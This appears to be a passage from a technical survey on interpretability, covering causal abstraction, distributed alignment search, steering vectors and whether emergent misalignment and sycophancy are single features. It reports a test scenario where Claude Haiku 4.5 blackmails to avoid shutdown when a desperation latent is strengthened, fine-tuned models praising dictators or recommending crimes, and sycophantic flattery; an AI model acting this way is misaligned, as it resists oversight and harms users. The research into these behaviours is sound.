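According to the causal view, a feature is a variable the network computes with, much like a variable in a computer program. We identify it by changing it and seeing what else changes. An internal state can track a property perfectly, even on new data, without affecting what the network does, and on this view such a state isn't a feature of the network's computation.

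This gives researchers another way to separate properties that coincide in the training data. In the classifier whose training dogs were all fluffy, for example, they can set a state for fur to the value it has for a smooth-skinned animal, leave a state for snouts alone, and see whether the classification changes. The view also doesn't require a feature to be a single direction. GPT-2's circle for the days of the week could be one variable, as long as moving the state around the circle changes the output in the right way.

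### Comparing a network with an algorithm

The main way to look for such variables is causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler algorithm for the same task. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a common framework for many interpretability methods, including SAEs and steering. In practice it has four steps:

1. Propose an algorithm for the task, and name its intermediate variables.
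2. Choose a part of the network's activations for each variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. Then run the base again, but set the chosen part to the value it had for the source. This is an interchange intervention.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "and". The algorithm copies its two inputs to the variables $V_1$ and $V_2$, and returns "true" if both are true. The network receives 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes

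$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

The network answers "true" if $o$ is above zero. This happens only when both inputs are 1 ($o = 0.08$), so it gets all four possible inputs right.

To see whether neuron $h_1$ plays the role of $V_1$, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, the swap makes $V_1$ true, and $V_2$ was already true, so the output should be "true". In the network, the swap changes $h_1$ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.94. This makes $o$ −0.26 and the answer "false", so $h_1$ does not play the role of $V_1$.

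The network does contain $V_1$, but spread across two neurons. Its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so the strength along the direction (0.94, 0.34) is exactly $x_1$. Swapping only this strength moves the activation from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). Now $o$ is 0.08 and the answer is "true", as in the algorithm.

### Searching for the right part of the activations

In a larger network nobody knows the right directions in advance. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations for the base and the source, and let the columns of $Q$ be directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The swap is

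$$h' = h_b + QQ^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

The new activation has the source's value within the subspace that $Q$ spans and the base's value everywhere else. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a random $Q$ and adjusts it by gradient descent until the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's output as closely as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns how many directions to use.

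The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). If $\hat f(b_i,s_i)$ is the network's answer after a swap from source $s_i$ into base $b_i$, and $g(b_i,s_i)$ is the algorithm's answer after the corresponding swap, then over $N$ pairs

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat f(b_i,s_i) = g(b_i,s_i)\right]$$

The "and" network has 16 possible pairs, and the direction (0.94, 0.34) scores 100%. Neuron $h_1$ scores 94%, because it gets only the pair worked through above wrong. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. An IIA figure is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial solution would score.

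Geiger and colleagues also trained a network on a harder task. It receives two pairs of objects and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. DAS aligned subspaces of the first hidden layer with an algorithm that computes separately whether each pair matches, with an IIA of 100%. The best alignment using separate groups of neurons reached 73%. For an algorithm that only stores the identity of the first object, DAS scored about 50%, which is chance level.

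They then checked whether the state for "the first two objects match" was really a record of the objects themselves, and found that it wasn't. A language model gave a different result. The task depended on whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car", and DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for this relation. But it split almost perfectly into two smaller subspaces, one for the identity of each word, so the later layers still had to work out how the words were related. This could matter a lot for new words, since a state for "these match" can apply to objects the network has never seen, whereas a record of two words doesn't include the relation between them. (The published IIA scores for both tasks come from the pairs that DAS was trained on, so they don't test this.)

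### What it means for a causal variable to generalise

On this view, a feature generalises if the same swap, with the same $Q$, has the effect on new inputs that the algorithm predicts. One task that Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* is to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The algorithm has one variable for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. They make new inputs by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which shouldn't matter to a model that uses this algorithm. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) report an IIA of around 85% for Alpaca, the language model in which researchers first studied this task, even in demanding tests outside the original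 domain.

A causal variable can generalise perfectly while the model gets worse. In the earlier example with two bird detectors, the algorithm "answer from the background" has an IIA of 100% on both datasets, although the model is right only half the time on the new one. The network kept using the same variable in the same way, but the algorithm was the wrong one for the task. "Answer from the bird" has an IIA of about 50% on both datasets, because IIA measures how often the model's decision after a swap matches the algorithm's, and swapping the bird detector's state never changes the model's decision.

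The "and" network can also fail if it later receives weaker signals, with 0.9 standing for true. The strength along (0.94, 0.34) still equals the first input, so the variable is in the same place, and switching that input on still raises $o$ by nearly as much (1.15 instead of 1.28). But $o$ now never gets above −0.11, so the network always outputs "false" and the IIA falls to 75%. A slightly lower threshold would make every output correct.

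### Two latents that both look like "green"

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of short research notes, includes an example of why activation patterns aren't enough. Two latents from a language model's cross-layer transcoder (a relative of the SAE) respond to the word "green" and to text about green things, and both directly raise the probability of words for green. When someone asks the model for the colour of grass, both are active on the same token.

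Inhibiting one of them changes the model's answer about grass from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other doesn't change the answer. The first latent connects to later latents for naming colours in various languages, including one that makes the model say "green". The second connects mainly to latents for hex codes, the six-character codes for colours on web pages. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex value of green. Inhibiting the second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

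Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of situation to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same. The difference shows only when somebody brings a magnet near. If we identified the two latents by what activates them, we would call both "the green feature". On the causal view, they are two features because they have different effects.

The hex latent also shows why anyone making a claim about generalisation has to state which inputs it covers. The latent is active for both questions but affects the answer to only one. An experimenter who tested it only on questions about grass would conclude that it does nothing, and one who tested it only on hex codes might expect it to change the answer about grass. A suitable algorithm would have to include the kind of question as another variable.

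To see whether a latent's later connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they inhibited it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group by how likely each was to have this effect. If the right latent is ranked $r$ out of $n$, the normalised rank is $(r-1)/(n-1)$, so a perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing averages 0.5.

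| Information about each latent | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same texts, plus the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| The same texts, plus its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The rankings were barely better than guessing when they used only activating texts, which is what researchers usually use to label latents. Adding the connections helped, though the best score is still far from 0. Ten groups is also a very small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The list of connections gives more weight to latents that are often active together, so it could be misleading for inputs where those latents are rarely active together.

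The note also examines latents related to desperation. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. Only one of the candidate latents had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it, and the model resorted to blackmail only when that latent was strengthened.

### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

DAS looks for variables only in linear subspaces. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and networks may well store some information in more complicated forms. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, if the map from activations to the algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task.

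The result depends mainly on two of the assumptions, that no layer loses any information about the input and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. A flexible enough map can then, roughly speaking, recover the whole input from the activation, carry out the algorithm itself, and pick a state that makes the network give the required answer. The network and the algorithm agree perfectly, but only because the map has carried out the algorithm.

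The problem also appears in experiments. One task is to complete a sentence in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to somebody, where the right continuation is "Mary". Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. A language model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map scored nearly 100% from the start. A linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

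The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. This choice has some justification, because each part of a network typically starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, which makes linear subspaces easy for the network to read. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to agree but can't justify the choice formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes have a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may partly learn the task. Geiger and colleagues had seen a related problem when they ran DAS on random networks. DAS achieved nothing in small ones, but its IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A successful map, linear or not, also needn't be the only one. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for the result that many algorithms can fit the same network.

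A better reply is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. Ordinary held-out examples are not enough, because in their other experiments the flexible maps worked on unseen examples of the same kind. The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that would make a memorised solution fail. On the causal view, then, generalisation is part of the evidence that a variable exists, as well as something we might want to know about it.

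### Dormant pathways

Linear maps have a problem of their own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input to its output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The signal goes through $h_3$. Neuron $h_1$ also contains the input but does not affect the output. Neuron $h_2$ has a strong connection to the output but is dormant, meaning it is zero for every input.

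With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as it should. But swapping along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction halfway between the two neurons that play no part in the computation, also changes the output to 5. This swap moves the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of $2\times 2+1=5$. It uses the difference between the inputs in $h_1$ to change the output through $h_2$, a route the network never normally uses.

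Testing on more inputs wouldn't expose this, because the swap gives the right output for every base and source. But suppose $h_1$ held a second input $u$ that equalled $x$ throughout the old data. If $u$ and $x$ differ in new data, a swap along the same direction gives $x + u' - u$, where $u'$ is the source's value of $u$, so the output changes by the difference in $u$ rather than in $x$. Swapping $h_3$ would still work. The direction that seemed to be a causal variable relied on a spurious correlation, like a classifier that relies on the background.

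Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using the task with Mary and John. The model has to track which name came first, and they used DAS to find a direction for this. They searched an MLP layer, a block of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. The middle column below shows how far a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the preference was reversed on average.

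| What the swap replaced | Fall in preference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that nothing reads | 127.5% | 63.1% |

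Makelov and colleagues found that the direction in the MLP layer had a sizeable effect, although replacing the whole layer had almost none. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, as expected if the effect came through a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and they accept it as a faithful representation of name order.

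Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reply that this check also rejects good directions. In the three-neuron network, Makelov and colleagues regard $h_3$ as the true variable. But the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so part of the $h_3$ direction counts as unread by the same definition. Without that part, swapping 5 into 1 gives only 1.8. Wu and colleagues also consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find any structure, given that GPT-2 gets more than 90% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure because networks often spread a signal over several components, and three shifts of this size would together change the answer.

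In a further experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues are surely right that such a direction could implement "return the source's answer" and nothing else. They recommend fitting DAS on many examples and testing it on different ones. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a dormant pathway can still pass the test as long as the new examples preserve the old correlation. Replacing the whole layer was more informative in GPT-2, because it showed that the layer normally contributes almost nothing.

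### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In the table above, even the good direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that this is common and mostly results from how researchers train DAS. They proved that if we split an activation into parts at right angles, the effects of swapping the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

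This is exact in the three-neuron network. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping $h_3$ changes the output by 4, swapping along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes it by 4, and swapping along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes it by −4. These changes add up to 4, which is the effect of swapping the whole activation. The DAS training objective usually keeps rewarding larger effects, so DAS tends to choose directions whose effect the rest of the activation would normally cancel. In this network, swapping along the most extreme direction raises the output from 1 to 9.3, although the source's output is 5.

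For one sentiment task in a small language model, training with the usual objective gave a direction whose effect was three times that of replacing the whole input. The excess mostly disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of replacing the whole input. They got similar results across fourteen models. The excess often doesn't show up in IIA, which measures only whether the answer flipped. An excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong, but a larger effect isn't evidence that the direction is a better variable. Swapping the whole state gives a reference for comparison that requires no training.

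### Steering vectors that work on some inputs

If a direction is a causal variable, pushing the activation along it should have a predictable effect on new inputs. In 2024 Tan and colleagues tested this with steering vectors for a range of behaviours in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B. According to the summary in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the effects varied greatly between inputs, and on a substantial share of inputs the vectors had the opposite of the intended effect.

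Some of this came from the format of the questions. The models were more likely to give certain answers, such as "A" rather than "B", even though the vectors were made from balanced data. Steering also worked better for some behaviours than others, and the two models largely agreed on which were easy to steer. When Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the effects were consistently smaller. The vectors carried over best where steering was least needed, in cases where the model already showed the behaviour without it.

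When inputs differ this much, an average effect, like accuracy, can change just because the mix of inputs does. Suppose a vector raises the score for some behaviour by 2 on 70% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, so its average effect is 1.1. If new data contains 40% of the first kind of input and 60% of the second, the average drops to 0.2, even though the vector's effect on each kind is unchanged. An experimenter who knew only the averages would say that the feature had failed to generalise. The two kinds of input might instead involve different computations, like the questions about grass and hex codes.

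A defender of causal variables can also point out that steering is a cruder intervention than a swap. Steering adds the same amount whatever value the variable already has, and can easily push it beyond any value that a real input would produce, whereas a swap uses a value the network computed itself. This probably explains some of steering's unreliability. But a swap within a subspace can also create an activation that no real input produces, such as (3, 2, 1) in the three-neuron network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats this as a general problem for interventions. An intervention that creates such an activation may show what the network would do in that state without showing how it handles any input it will actually receive.

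## Whether a whole-model behaviour is itself a feature

People usually describe a language model by what it does, such as refusing dangerous requests or doing arithmetic well. Researchers sometimes turn such a description into a claim about features, as when they refer to a model's "sycophancy direction". Sycophancy is the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. They may mean that the behaviour itself, a pattern in the outputs, is a feature, or that one internal feature produces the behaviour. The two claims are easy to confuse, but only the second helps much in predicting how the model will behave on new data. If a single feature produces flattery on every subject, then training that strengthens it in conversations about poetry should also lead to more flattery about business plans.

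### Every behaviour is a direction at the last layer

Let $h$ be a language model's final activation. The model gives each token $k$ in its vocabulary a score $u_k^{\top}h$, where $u_k$ is a fixed list of weights, and converts the scores to probabilities. The log-odds of answering "yes" rather than "no" are therefore

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = (u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}})^{\top}h$$

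This is the strength of the activation along a direction, so the model has a "yes" feature in the sense of the earlier section on directions. The direction passes the tracking test on any data because the activation along it always matches the answer the model favours. It also passes the effect test because adding a fixed multiple of it to $h$ changes the log-odds by the same amount for every input.

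But these successes follow from the arithmetic of the last layer, so every model has them. Even the Waterbirds networks that relied on the background have a last-layer direction that matches their answers perfectly, including the wrong ones. The direction also doesn't depend on the reasons for the answers. A model that says "yes" to true claims and one that says "yes" to whatever the user believes could have the same final weights. Longer behaviours involve more bookkeeping because a model writes one token at a time, but the last layer still determines the probability of every token. If a last-layer direction were enough to make a behaviour a feature, every behaviour would be a feature and every such feature would generalise.

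### Stricter conditions

Work on refusal, sycophancy and misalignment suggests a more demanding standard. A behaviour counts as a feature if some internal state meets these conditions:

- It is one state. Researchers choose a direction, or a subspace with few dimensions, and use the same one for every input.
- It comes before the output, in layers that still leave the model with most of the relevant processing to do.
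- It is active across contexts that have no subject or wording in common.
- Adding it produces the behaviour, and removing it stops the behaviour.
- It does better than a random state of the same size in both kinds of intervention.

Requiring the state to come before the output excludes the log-odds direction. Requiring a single small state excludes replacing the entire activation, which is another trivial solution. Without the requirement of unrelated contexts, a state that only makes a model praise poems could pass for a flattery feature. The random control is necessary because a large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes.

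The most debatable condition is that removing the state must stop the behaviour. A network may have backups, and a state that produces a behaviour by itself is surely of interest even if another state can take over. But the condition is worth keeping for claims about generalisation. If the behaviour survives the removal of the state, we can't infer that the behaviour will stop on new data just because the state no longer works there. The condition can be met in degrees, since removal may eliminate all of a behaviour or a third of it.

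The refusal direction mentioned in the first section is the example to follow for this kind of evidence, because adding it induces refusal and removing it suppresses refusal. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, credits this result to Arditi and colleagues.

### Emergent misalignment

A harder case is a behaviour that nobody trained the model to show. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. On eight questions they had selected, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when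 they presented the same code as material for a security course.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer. A score carries very little information about how to be malicious in general, so the researchers suggest that training may draw on something already present in the model.

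To find it, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle of GPT-4o. They compared each latent's average activation on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 latents whose activation had risen strongly. They then steered the model with each one and chose the ten that controlled misalignment best. Strengthening these latents made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

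The strongest of the ten is active on the speech of morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent, using "persona" to mean a character with consistent traits. Several of the others relate to sarcasm. The researchers propose that a model learns many personas from its original training texts, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones that make bad advice more likely. Because these personas also behave badly in other ways, the model's behaviour changes on other subjects too.

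### One persona or several

The toxic persona latent meets several of the conditions. It is in a middle layer, it affects answers on unrelated subjects, and its change in activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the main experiments. But it doesn't account for the whole behaviour. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Different bad datasets also led to different mixtures of misbehaviour, and no single latent reproduced any of these mixtures.

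In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the same variety in four smaller open models. About a fifth of the latents they selected made an ordinary model misaligned. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, while fine-tuning that model on bad data raised it to at most 35%. In Gemma 2 9B, three latents each raised the share above 30%, but one produced dreams of world domination, another rigid views about men and women, and the third calls to mass action.

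They also compared their selection with random latents from the 200 that fine-tuning had strengthened most. At the most effective strength that left the text coherent, the random latents produced an average of between 0.06% and 0.20% misaligned answers in the three models tested, and the selected latents produced between 2.2% and 4.6%. The selected latents clearly cause more misalignment, although most of them have little effect.

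A latent that was good at causing misalignment was not always good at removing it. The strongest latents in Gemma 2 and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B failed to correct the misaligned models across all the subjects tested. Strengthening latents associated with safety or with being an assistant, which fine-tuning had weakened, worked about as well as weakening the latents that caused misalignment. So there are several ways to turn the behaviour on or off, and "the misalignment feature" is a misleading name for any one latent. However, these latents could all be directions within one small subspace, which can still be a single state.

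### Removing a subspace before the behaviour forms

Nadaf looked for such a subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a released chat model, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing them as carefully cautious. Since the answer was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. Nadaf used the largest differences to define a four-dimensional subspace, out of 5,120 dimensions, for each of four subject areas.

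The persona subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical, whereas random subspaces would overlap by 0.0008. This alone proves little, because subspaces for formal and casual writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80. It is more informative that the shared persona subspace lay about 82% outside the shared style subspace.

Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. In other experiments, Nadaf removed it only after fine-tuning, or added it to the original model.

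| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same intervention with a random subspace or vector |
|---|---|---|
| None, after fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% | – |
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removed from the fine-tuned model as it answers | Falls by 36% | Rises by 1.6% |
| Added to the original model | Up to 45.4% | 0% |

Adding more of the subspace raised misalignment steadily, from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. This is strong evidence that the subspace is sufficient for the behaviour. Nadaf also improved on most earlier work by fixing the subspace before the misaligned models existed, so it can't simply be a summary of what fine-tuning did to them.

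The evidence that the subspace is necessary is more mixed. Removing it during training prevented the behaviour entirely, but removing it after training eliminated only about a third of the behaviour. The fine-tuned model may have other ways of producing misaligned answers, or removing the subspace while the model answers may be a weaker intervention.

A bigger problem is that, with the subspace removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. It followed the bad advice from its training data at a rate of 0.000, compared with 0.902 without the intervention. If the model never learned to give bad advice on the training subject, it is not surprising that it didn't give bad advice on others. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention might have removed the capacity to represent a bad character at all. The measure of narrow behaviour is also not independent of the measure of broad misalignment,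 because both use the same alignment scores.

Results from OpenAI suggest that further training can remove nearly all of a model's broad misalignment while leaving some of its narrow habit of writing insecure code. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and trained it further on good answers. Misalignment fell from about 15% to 0.1% after 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% after 120 examples of good health advice. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code.

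Nadaf's result is also limited because it comes from a single-author preprint about one model with 14 billion parameters. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace but probably contained much less of the activation, since a few random dimensions out of 5,120 contain well under 1% of it on average. Nadaf did not run a control that contained as much of the activation as the persona subspace. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning on code, the educational version led to misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5–8.0%) than the insecure version (1.8–5.2%), the reverse of the original finding. However, Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt did the same kind of removal at two other model sizes and that misalignment fell in both.

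### Agreement, sycophancy and praise

The word "sycophancy" may cover several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, the agreement is sycophantic, but if the user says 6, it is genuine. Sycophantic praise means telling the user how brilliant they are, whatever the answer. The main experiments used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so ignorance can't explain the sycophantic agreement.

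The direction for each behaviour was the average activation for examples that showed it minus the average for examples that did not. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat after layer 30. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout.

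They then steered the models along each direction. The figures below are changes in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
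| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The case for separating praise from agreement is good. Steering Qwen towards praise left sycophantic agreement close to zero, although it could have risen much higher.

The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker than the table suggests. Before steering, the models agreed with practically every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. A single feature for agreement would give the same results. Strengthening it would make the model accept more incorrect claims, but there was little room to increase its agreement with correct ones. Weakening it would make the model reject correct claims, but there was little room to reduce its agreement with incorrect ones.

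The geometry has a similar alternative explanation. Suppose the middle layers have one direction for whether the model agrees and a perpendicular direction, of equal length, for whether the claim is true. Each activation is then a pair (agreement, truth), with values of +1 or −1, and suppose the four combinations are equally common. Sycophantic agreement is (1, −1) and the average of the other three is (−1/3, 1/3), so subtracting gives a direction of (4/3, −4/3). The direction for genuine agreement is likewise (4/3, 4/3), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0. If the early layers contain only the agreement direction, both calculations give (4/3, 0) there, and the similarity is 1. The measured change from 0.99 to 0.07 is therefore what we would expect if the model has one agreement feature throughout and works out whether the claim is true between the early and middle layers.

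Tests on other data give some support to the view that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate. On a set of commonly misunderstood questions, 49.8% of the model's answers agreed with the user's misinformation before steering, so sycophantic agreement had room to rise or fall. Steering sycophantic agreement changed it at least 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behaviour. But genuine agreement made up only 6.2% of answers before steering, so it couldn't have fallen far. In long conversations built on a false assumption, the sycophancy direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement direction. It is not obvious why the directions would differ in this way if there were only a single agreement feature. However, they had similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position (0.14 and 0.10).

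Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" successfully with one vector, but this is compatible with false agreement and praise having separate directions. If their sycophantic examples contained both behaviours, the average difference would be roughly the sum of the two directions, and steering along it would change both. This is the same problem as with dogs and fluff, where two properties coincide in the data.

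Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by apparent motive instead: warmth, the wish for approval, and the avoidance of conflict. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to play a character with each motive in 948 situations. The activations separated the three types perfectly, but a language model that saw only the answers identified the type 57.8% of the time. Adding a few directions for each type to a neutral run recovered 86% of the change in behaviour for warmth, 98% for the wish for approval and 40% for the avoidance of conflict. Removing the same directions had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer, after allowing for the effect of random directions.

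By the conditions above, these states are sufficient, at least for warmth and approval-seeking, but not necessary. But the removal test was fairly mild. It changed one layer, only at the last token, and left the instruction to play a character in the prompt, where later layers could attend to it again. The types also share a dominant direction, so even a model with three kinds of sycophancy could have one state common to all of them.

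Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, treat sycophancy as a sum of SAE latents instead of looking for one state. They had a model rewrite answers at seven levels, from strongly opposed to the user to strongly sycophantic, and selected latents whose average activation rose steadily with the level. The sum gives one number per answer, which may be a useful measure, but it doesn't show that the network computes sycophancy as one quantity, since log-odds at the last layer also give one number per answer.

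### Arithmetic without one arithmetic feature

Being able to add is as recognisable a behaviour as flattery, but it may not come from a single mechanism. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue that language models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. No single neuron computes the sum, but the right answer tends to end up with the highest score.

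An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose a model has to add 36 and 58, and three heuristics apply:

- The first number is in the thirties and the second is in the fifties, so the answer is between 80 and 98.
- The last digits are 6 and 8, so the answer ends in 4.
- The first number is at least 35 and the second is at least 55, so the answer is at least 90.

If each heuristic adds one point to every answer it allows, 94 gets three points and every other answer gets at most two. Without the heuristic for last digits, 94 ties with every other number from 90 to 98. Without the heuristic that requires the answer to be at least 90, it ties with 84. For 12 + 71, the model would need a different set of heuristics.

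Together, these neurons are the machinery for addition, and a different part of it works on each problem. A defender of single features could call the whole group "the addition feature", and adding or removing it might well turn the behaviour on or off, but there would be no one state to follow from old sums to new ones. The output does have a direction for "94 rather than 84", but this just records the total number of points.

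Later work applies the idea to comparisons. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that helps predict the model's answer but doesn't fully implement the correct rule. When 5 kilometres is compared with 800 metres, for example, the larger number points to 800 metres as the longer distance, while the larger unit points to 5 kilometres. The paper presents this as a simplified account that doesn't uniquely identify the model's mechanism, which is sensible because many algorithms can fit the same network.

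### Whether personas open access to other circuits

A model could use many separate circuits and still have a few states that control which of them it uses. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) propose roughly this for personas. They hypothesise that persona vectors, directions that represent character traits, are "gateway features". In their account, a model's weights already contain circuits for both helpful and malicious answers, and the model's position along a persona vector determines which ones are active.

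Beckmann and Butlin's main argument starts from how little a model can learn from narrow training. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and the model then said it wanted to invite Hitler to dinner. The training can't have taught the model anything about dinner guests, so the ability to produce such an answer must have been there already. They also point out that some common kinds of fine-tuning can learn to add the same vector to every activation. If that vector points along an existing persona direction, fine-tuning is the same operation as steering.

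This is a convincing argument that the knowledge existed beforehand, but it doesn't show that one direction controls access to it. Several latents can induce misalignment, in different forms, and safety-related latents can suppress it. Training can also produce a behaviour without using a blocked direction. Nadaf cites work by Chen and colleagues in which a penalty on a trait's direction failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. In another study, a penalty on misalignment latents worked at first, but misalignment returned when training continued.

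Beckmann and Butlin also point out that steering with persona vectors works best in the middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones. This fits the idea that the vector is a gateway, a switch that must be set before the model selects a circuit, but it fits an ordinary input to a calculation equally well. Changing any input has no effect once the model has worked out the answer.

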